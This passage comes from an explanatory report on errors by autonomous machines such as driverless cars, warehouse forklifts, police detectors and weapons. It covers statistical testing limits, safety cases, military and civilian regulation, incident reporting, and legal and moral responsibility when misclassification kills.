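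Waymo's safety statistics combine many software releases because each release has too few miles to assess separately. The August release was the latest for about 11 weeks, during which the fleet would have driven roughly 35 million miles, at almost 15 million a month. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be about 8.6 per 100 million miles, seven times the national average. Combining releases is reasonable when each update is small, but the combined rate can look good even if one release is bad.

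A new kind of road can also expose errors that the old roads did not. After Waymo's cars began using freeways, the company had to recall its software because of problems in construction zones. The correction made the cars better at recognizing these zones and made them slow down there, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not have revealed the problem, because it excludes freeways. It also includes little driving in snow.

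Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because humans had caused all of these crashes, the test could not include errors that only software makes, such as Cruise's car pulling over with a woman underneath it.

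A simulator can run a billion miles overnight, but the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the engineers leave out a situation that the car cannot handle, more simulated miles will not reveal the failure. Staged tests use real sensors and brakes, but they cover few situations, and a dummy on a motorised track moves more predictably than a frightened person.

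In war, the enemy looks for situations where a weapon fails. Suppose a weapon passes 300 trials against rocket launchers, and the enemy then hides its launchers under hay bales. The army may retrain the software to detect the hidden launchers, which puts farm trucks carrying hay at risk. The 1% bound no longer applies, because both the software and the targets have changed.

Mileage is more useful when engineers combine it with other evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini describes work with colleagues on how much a driving record adds to the confidence engineers already had. In an invented example, engineers are 90% sure before launch that a car will cause 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles, and they see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw raises the rate to 12. A flawed car would have only a 5% chance of driving 25 million miles without a death, compared with 97% for a sound one,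 so after 25 million death-free miles the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

If the flaw would raise the rate only to 1.2, the human average, the same miles would reduce its probability from 10% to about 8%. Test driving can rule out a terrible car quickly, but it takes far longer to distinguish a good car from an average one. The result also depends on the engineers' initial confidence, which must come from a source other than mileage.

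### How a safety case works

A safety case brings that other evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of one for the warehouse forklift might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The forklift will stop before it hits a worker crouching in an aisle |
| Argument | A separate scanner detects any solid object in the forklift's path early enough for it to stop, whatever label the main software gives the object |
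| Evidence | The forklift stopped in time in 3,000 varied trials with a crouching dummy |
| Doubt | Every dummy wore light-coloured clothing, and dark clothing reflects less laser light |

If the trials were independent, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the share of workers missed at 0.1%. At that rate, a forklift that meets a crouching worker 500 times a year could still miss one every two years. The doubt about clothing weakens the evidence further. The engineers could repeat the trials with dark clothing and run the forklift more slowly until they have the results.

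Several standards guide this work for driverless cars. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case should cover and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. ISO 21448 deals with harm caused by what Koopman calls functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but cannot handle a situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components of road vehicles, including their training data. If a car's software might miss crouching pedestrians, engineers could use ISO 21448 to look for that weakness and ISO/PAS 8800 to check whether the training data included enough examples of them. UL 4600 would help them check the overall safety case for gaps.

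Critics say that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had been in service for 30 years must be safe.

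Defenders reply that engineers can have this bias under any method, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Some methods make engineers list the reasons each claim might be false, such as the doubt about clothing, and address each one. The defenders' reply is good if the critics are independent and can delay the launch, but Leveson's objection is stronger if the company chooses the reviewers and has already announced a launch date.

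Waymo uses a safety case, a formal argument that its system is safe, and checks each new release against set criteria. The school-bus error apparently got through this process, so developers also need to correct such arguments using evidence from the road.

### Testing weapons

Before a military fields a weapon, engineers check it against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. This can reveal errors in the specification itself, such as criteria for enemy missiles that also fit a friendly jet, if friendly jets take part in the test.

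In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this testing. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The defence bill that a Senate committee drafted in June would instead add to the office's duties, requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help reveal errors too rare to appear in trials.

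If a two-thirds cut reduced a programme from 300 trials to 100, the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures would rise from 1% to 3%. But the armed services run most of the trials, so the cut is more likely to reduce independent scrutiny of the results. The article *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* says that states may also rush to deploy weapons without enough testing when they feel threatened by a rival's progress.

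Software that only recommends targets also needs testing. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that militaries deploy such systems without transparent testing, which makes compliance with the laws of war harder to judge.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers. Its tests also do not check whether the software recognises the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the emblems that mark people and objects protected by the Geneva Conventions. Training data come mostly from combat, so these emblems appear to be missing from the data or treated as background. Aid workers may also look like soldiers to the software because they often travel in armoured convoys and keep in radio contact.

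The essay proposes a pass-or-fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to confirm that someone had checked it against the aid groups and civilian conditions in the area. Both proposals are practical, but the test needs many scenes to show that fatal errors are rare. If the software recommended no strikes in 300 varied scenes with marked ambulances, testers could conclude only that it would recommend strikes in fewer than 1% of such scenes.

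The emblem test would also not have helped some of the victims the essay describes. In Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, missiles hit civilian cars that people had loaded with water jugs. The essay suggests that software trained to find car bombs may have flagged these cars, but says nobody outside the militaries can know. Most civilians carry no emblem, so testers need to check that the software doesn't treat the lack of one as evidence of an enemy, as Patriot's software did with the Tornado's missing IFF reply.

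## Laws, military policy and responsibility

No treaty sets a maximum error rate for a weapon. The law of war regulates the people who plan and carry out attacks, so whether a misdirected strike was illegal depends on what they knew about the target and how they checked it. Laws for civilian machines place more of the burden on manufacturers and employers.

### How the law of attack treats a wrong label

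The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept the basic rules of distinction and proportionality as binding custom.

| Rule | What attackers must do | How a misclassification can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives, and treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | The software labels a farmer a fighter and reports no doubt |
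| Proportionality | Hold fire if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The software misses a child near the target, so the expected harm looks too low |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian | The operator sees only the label, or cannot contact the weapon |

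A soldier who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rule of distinction. Lawyers judge the decision by the information the attacker had, or should have had, at the time. When software supplies that information, they have to ask whether relying on the software in that place was reasonable.

The same software can leave more doubt in one place than in another. With the imaginary weapon detector described earlier, 99% of alarms were correct where one person in ten was armed, but only about 1% were correct in a crowd with very few armed people. A commander who attacked someone in that crowd based on the alarm alone could not reasonably claim to have no doubt. The protocol gives no percentage for how much doubt is too much, so engineers can't copy a threshold from the law.

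Proportionality is even harder to program, because military advantage and civilian deaths have no common unit. Commanders also make this judgement before launch, and a market may open beside the target while the drone spends six hours searching. If nobody can contact the drone, commanders have to take every precaution before launch, which is a legal argument for keeping the search short and the area small.

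Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is always illegal. For most other weapons, legality depends on the conditions of use. Reviewers of an image-guided drone would need its error rates in each kind of terrain and an estimate of how many harmless objects it would examine in one flight. They might approve it for use on the open sea but not in a harbour full of fishing boats.

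A software update can make the review out of date, so reviewers need to reassess the weapon after each significant change. Each state also conducts its own reviews. The protocol created no body to inspect them, and governments rarely publish them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A military can adopt stricter rules than the law of war. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

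The directive does not define "appropriate". Tan notes that in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input, and a commander can satisfy the requirement for judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch. However, a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

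The testing rules are more specific and require weapons to work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The armed services must also test changes made after the first operational trials. The U.S. Department of Defense has its research chief oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures.

A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't get that input, so it has to break off.

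Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Someone has to decide whether, for example, retraining a drone to find rocket launchers under hay bales is a substantial change.

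Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people. Patriot would probably qualify, since it fires at missiles and aircraft while an operator watches. The exemption can therefore cover weapons that endanger people, because aircraft may have crews, as did two of the jets Patriot shot down in 2003.

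The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software such as Maven, which ranks targets for people to approve, therefore does not need the senior review, although a wrong recommendation can be just as deadly. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the separate legal review.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of early December there was no public sign of a revised version, and the 2023 text appeared to remain in force. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

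The White House wanted to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial or open-source AI, according to the memorandum, which Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, quoted in a letter to the defense secretary. He warned that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. Allies might then restrict American access to their bases and airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assigned anyone to study civilian harm from autonomous weapons. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

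Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the automation-bias experiments described earlier, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in its weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might attack their own troops, but less reason to reject one whose errors kill only foreign civilians, because the army doesn't suffer those losses. Horowitz himself wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

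The Pentagon is reorganising to field these weapons faster. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it plans to nominate a commander for the new command by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by October. The command's approved mission is to build unmanned weapons rapidly and cheaply. If the revised directive also shortens testing, it will weaken one of the main checks on the pressure for speed just as that pressure increases.

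### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the directive's review process into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, also describes what human judgment should involve. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

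Those records would address the problem Airwars encountered in Iraq, where the US military could not say whether AI had helped choose a target. A strict reading of the requirement to allow intervention would also rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch. But the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the military would probably argue for a looser reading. The draft bans AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

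The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than deaths. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 uses and comes close to doing so 30 times as often. After 1,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that it has not yet attacked a wrong target, but the repository should contain about three near misses. However, somebody has to notice a near miss to record it, and the operators of a drone that sends back no video cannot see that it almost hit a school bus.

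In June 2026, the bill had not reached the Senate floor, NOTUS reported, and these provisions were still a committee draft. They can become law only if the Senate and House agree on a common text and the president signs it. Negotiators often change or drop such provisions.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

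An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 preparing for a treaty it had no authority to negotiate. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN General Assembly had asked members to finish this work "with a view to future negotiations". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed starting those negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

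The conference ended after 4 am on Saturday 21 November. The table compares the expert group's old task, from a United Nations report (2025), with two versions of the new one, from Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Stage | What states were to do |
|---|---|
| Expert group's task, 2024 to 2026 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
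| Proposal at about 2 am on the last night | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Adopted text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States now have until 2028 to write a full instrument rather than a set of elements, which is some progress. But the adopted text does not commit them to binding rules, so the result could be legally binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

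The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to the AFP report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026). Løvold writes that the last objections came from Russia, which opposed the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The final sessions were closed and his publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but his account is credible on this point because AFP also attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition.

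Most states supported a treaty, though counts vary with the question. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate in August, including 66 members of the convention, just over half its membership. In October, 50 states called for a strict mandate, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. AFP put support for binding rules at around 100 countries in November.

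Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short. States that want binding rules sooner could write a treaty elsewhere, where no single country could veto it. Other states did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States and Russia have stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one too.

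### Whether to ban, regulate or rely on existing law

The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Red Cross's law blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Part of its case is moral, since many people think it is wrong for a machine to decide that someone should die, even if it identifies that person correctly.

The risk of misclassification is a more practical argument. A tank can be recognised by its appearance, but whether a person is a lawful target also depends on their conduct. Attacking a soldier becomes illegal once they surrender or collapse from a wound, even though their uniform has not changed. Software trained on uniforms and rifles could recognise both perfectly and still kill someone who is not a lawful target.

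Opponents of a ban on machines targeting people can reply that most of the deaths described in earlier sections came from attacks aimed at objects. Patriot's software was looking for missiles, the drone in Zaporizhzhia was probably looking for propane tanks, and planners chose a building in Minab. The ban would have prevented none of these deaths, though it would have covered the drones that reportedly attacked whatever they saw near Chasiv Yar. The ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update could add "person" to a drone's list of targets without changing the hardware. These are good reasons to add other rules, but not to allow machines to target people.

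Regulation would permit some autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, area and duration. Limits on area and duration reduce wrong matches even if the classifier is poor. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has favoured limits on all three since 2021, along with bans on targeting people and on weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. In August, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain.

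Phrases such as "limited area" mean little without numbers, and outsiders can't inspect a weapon's software during an attack. An army that is losing a war may also loosen the limits. Mandatory records would help investigators afterwards, but only if the weapon sent its data back before it exploded.

Russia and the United States put more trust in existing law and national controls. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, reports that the United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon, including future ones. A new treaty might adopt definitions that soon become outdated, and a badly written one could also forbid software that makes attacks safer, such as a missile camera that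 can only cancel a strike.

Existing law requires people to act reasonably, but states have not agreed how accurate software must be before relying on it is reasonable. National controls are also easy to reverse, as the order to rewrite the American directive in 90 days showed. Existing law is therefore necessary but gives civilians weak protection from errors that nobody foresaw. Limits on where autonomous weapons operate, for how long and against which targets would reduce those errors most directly, and states could adopt them alongside a ban on targeting people.

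### European rules for civilian machines

Civilian robots are subject to more detailed preventive rules than military robots. On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive that took little account of machines that learn. The new regulation covers machines such as factory arms and driverless forklifts but excludes weapons.

Manufacturers will have to assess how a machine's behaviour might change after sale and keep a learning control system within its defined task and space. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, pets and obstacles that could create a risk. A supervisor must be able to stop it remotely. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record its software's safety decisions and keep that data for a year.

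For the warehouse forklift, such a record could show whether the software detected a worker but mislabelled them, or never detected anyone. The regulation does not specify how many people the forklift may fail to recognise, so manufacturers will have to rely on technical standards for much of that detail.

An independent body must check safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. This rule clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether the rule covers a detector that stops learning before sale, although that detector can misclassify a crouching worker just as easily.

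The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs, declare the system's accuracy and design it so that people can supervise it. The act also explicitly requires them to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including some by police, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

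The AI Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also may not cover every dangerous civilian use. For example, a camera program that scans for guns without identifying anyone, like the one at Kenwood High School, does not obviously fall under any of the police uses listed in the act.

### American rules for cars, workplaces and police

The United States has no equivalent general law for autonomous machines. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and need no federal approval before putting driverless software on the road. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and demand a recall. States decide whether a driverless service may operate, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permit.

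Workplace law puts the main duty on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots, but employers must guard dangerous machines, cut their power during maintenance and keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. These rules address most of the deaths Layne counted. They are less suited to mobile robots whose danger lies in their perception software, because employers usually cannot test or change that software. Industry safety standards for robots cover more of this danger, but compliance is generally voluntary.

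Police face no national rules on armed robots. A 2021 California law requires elected local officials to approve police use of military-style equipment, including robots, which is why San Francisco's supervisors had to vote. Under *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case, courts judge police use of force by whether a reasonable officer on the scene with the same information would have acted the same way.

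Under this standard, a false alert could help to excuse a shooting it caused, because an officer who has been told that a boy has a gun may reasonably be more afraid of him. A plaintiff would then have to focus on the people who chose the threshold, sent the alert or failed to pass on its cancellation.

### Duties to report incidents

An organisation can correct a rare error across its machines only after learning of it. Reporting duties therefore protect people from repeats of the error, but these duties vary widely.

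| Setting | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk AI, once the duties apply | The provider, to a national authority | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, or 10 for a death |
| US driverless cars | The company, to NHTSA | Five days for the most serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones |
| US workplaces | The employer, to OSHA | Eight hours for a death, 24 for a hospital stay, amputation or lost eye |
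| US consumer robots | The maker, importer or seller, to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | 24 hours after learning of a dangerous defect |
| US autonomous weapons, under the Senate draft | The military, to its own repository | Not yet set |

Reports with the shortest deadlines can be less informative. An employer can tell OSHA within eight hours that a robot crushed someone without knowing what the robot's sensors detected. NHTSA's reports at least identify the automated system, which let researchers compare Waymo with human drivers. But a company can still file on time and leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did.

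Police have weaker reporting duties. The FBI collects national data on serious uses of force, but local departments don't have to take part. Nobody has to report a false alarm that frightens a student but causes no injury. The Senate draft is unusual in covering near misses, though it would apply only to the military.

Aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report close calls confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate or punish them. A similar system for robots would need to preserve the sensor data, the label, the score and the threshold, along with the operator's description. Without these records, investigators could count near misses but would struggle to tell a misclassification from a specification error.

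### Why an unforeseen error is rarely a crime

After a death, the law offers several ways to hold someone responsible, and each requires different proof.

| Route | What has to be proved | Difficulty with an unforeseen misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| War crime | That a person intended to attack civilians, or in some courts was reckless | The attacker believed the label |
| Command responsibility | That a commander failed to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | The machine's error is not a crime |
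| State responsibility | That a state's agents broke an international rule | A reasonable mistake may break no rule |
| Product liability | That a defect in the product caused the harm | Every detector makes some errors |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. If a commander believes a label that wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter, the commander intends to hit a fighter. Some courts accept less than full intent. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness was enough but negligence was not.

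Recklessness means going ahead despite a known and serious risk, so a commander's liability for the same software error can change over time. The commander may be blameless the first time a drone attacks a tractor, but a prosecutor has a much better case if the drones have hit three tractors in a week and the commander sends them over farmland again. This gives commanders an incentive to avoid learning about errors, unless the law also punishes them for failing to investigate.

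Command responsibility covers commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes. But it requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one, so a prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly for the decision to launch. That could be hard. In Tan's example, a commander approves an attack on one formation of tanks, which scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks and attacks something it should not, it is unclear whether the original approval makes the commander responsible.

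Domestic criminal law can punish people for deaths they did not intend. Arizona, for example, charged the Uber safety driver with negligent homicide. But prosecutors usually need to identify a person who made an unreasonable decision, and that person may be the one nearest the machine rather than the one best able to prevent the error.

### When a state or manufacturer has to pay

A state is legally responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so victims do not have to identify the soldier or programmer at fault. They still have to show that the state broke a legal rule and find a court that can hear the claim. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority.

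Relatives of the 290 people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that built the ship's combat system. A US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Iran also took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Families in a country with less diplomatic influence might have received nothing.

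Under Crootof's proposal, a state would compensate civilians for accidental harm whether or not anyone had acted unreasonably. But states have to agree to such a system, and those whose militaries cause the most harm have the most reason to refuse, because they would pay the most.

Product liability fits civilian robots better. A new EU directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

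A wrong label does not automatically make a product legally defective. If a detector misses one person in 100,000 and no available detector does better, the manufacturer can argue that the error was unavoidable. A claim is stronger when a safer design existed, and many American states require the claimant to identify one. In the Uber case, lawyers for Elaine Herzberg's family could have pointed to software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which Uber adopted after the crash. Uber settled with the family, so no court decided whether the original software was defective.

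### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Even if a victim's family receives money, they may want to know who was to blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that nobody would be to blame for deaths caused by some autonomous weapons, and that using those weapons would therefore be unethical. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame the responsibility gap.

Sparrow starts from the premise that fighting a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death. He regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he thinks an army should not use a type of weapon that typically has this effect. He makes a similar objection to landmines, because nobody decides which person they kill.

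Sparrow then imagines an intelligent aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not made a mistake, and it has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. He considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers built a machine that can make choices they did not predict, and they may have warned the army about this.
- The commander ordered the aircraft into battle but did not control what it decided there.
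- The machine made the choice but cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Sparrow argues that the more independent a machine is, the less fair it is to blame the people who build or use it. Requiring a human to approve each attack would solve this problem for a time. But he expects armies to drop that requirement as battles get faster, because the reasons for building such weapons are also reasons for letting them fire without approval.

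Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, replies that the machine only carries out decisions that people built into it, so those people remain responsible even if they did not foresee every result. This is convincing for Patriot, whose engineers wrote the criteria that the Tornado happened to meet. It is less convincing for a trained classifier, because nobody chose the features that make it mistake a hoe for a rifle. But people still choose the training images, the threshold and where the classifier is used, and they can make those choices carelessly.

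Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare an autonomous weapon with a bridge. Engineers cannot make a bridge that will never fail, so society decides how much risk to tolerate. Builders who exceed that risk are to blame for a collapse, but if they keep within it, a collapse may be nobody's fault, and this does not make bridges unethical. The comparison works best if the people at risk also benefit. A town that uses a bridge has some reason to accept the danger, whereas a civilian in a drone's search area gains nothing from the drone and had no say in how much risk to tolerate.

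Misclassification is a different problem from the one Sparrow describes, because his example explicitly excludes targeting errors. A classifier that mistakes a farmer for a fighter has no reasons of its own, so its independence does not relieve the people who built and used it of responsibility. Responsibility is still hard to assign because the relevant knowledge is spread among them. The engineers know which objects the software confuses, the testers know how few night scenes they tried, and the commander knows that farmers work in the area after dark. Even if each acts reasonably on what they know, the system may still kill a farmer.

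An army can narrow this gap before launch by making one named officer collect that information and sign for the weapon's use in a particular place. The officer would then be responsible for accepting a known risk, much as an artillery commander is. Nobody could fairly blame the officer for an error that careful testing could not realistically have found. The state could still compensate the victim's family, explain what happened and withdraw the software until engineers corrected it.
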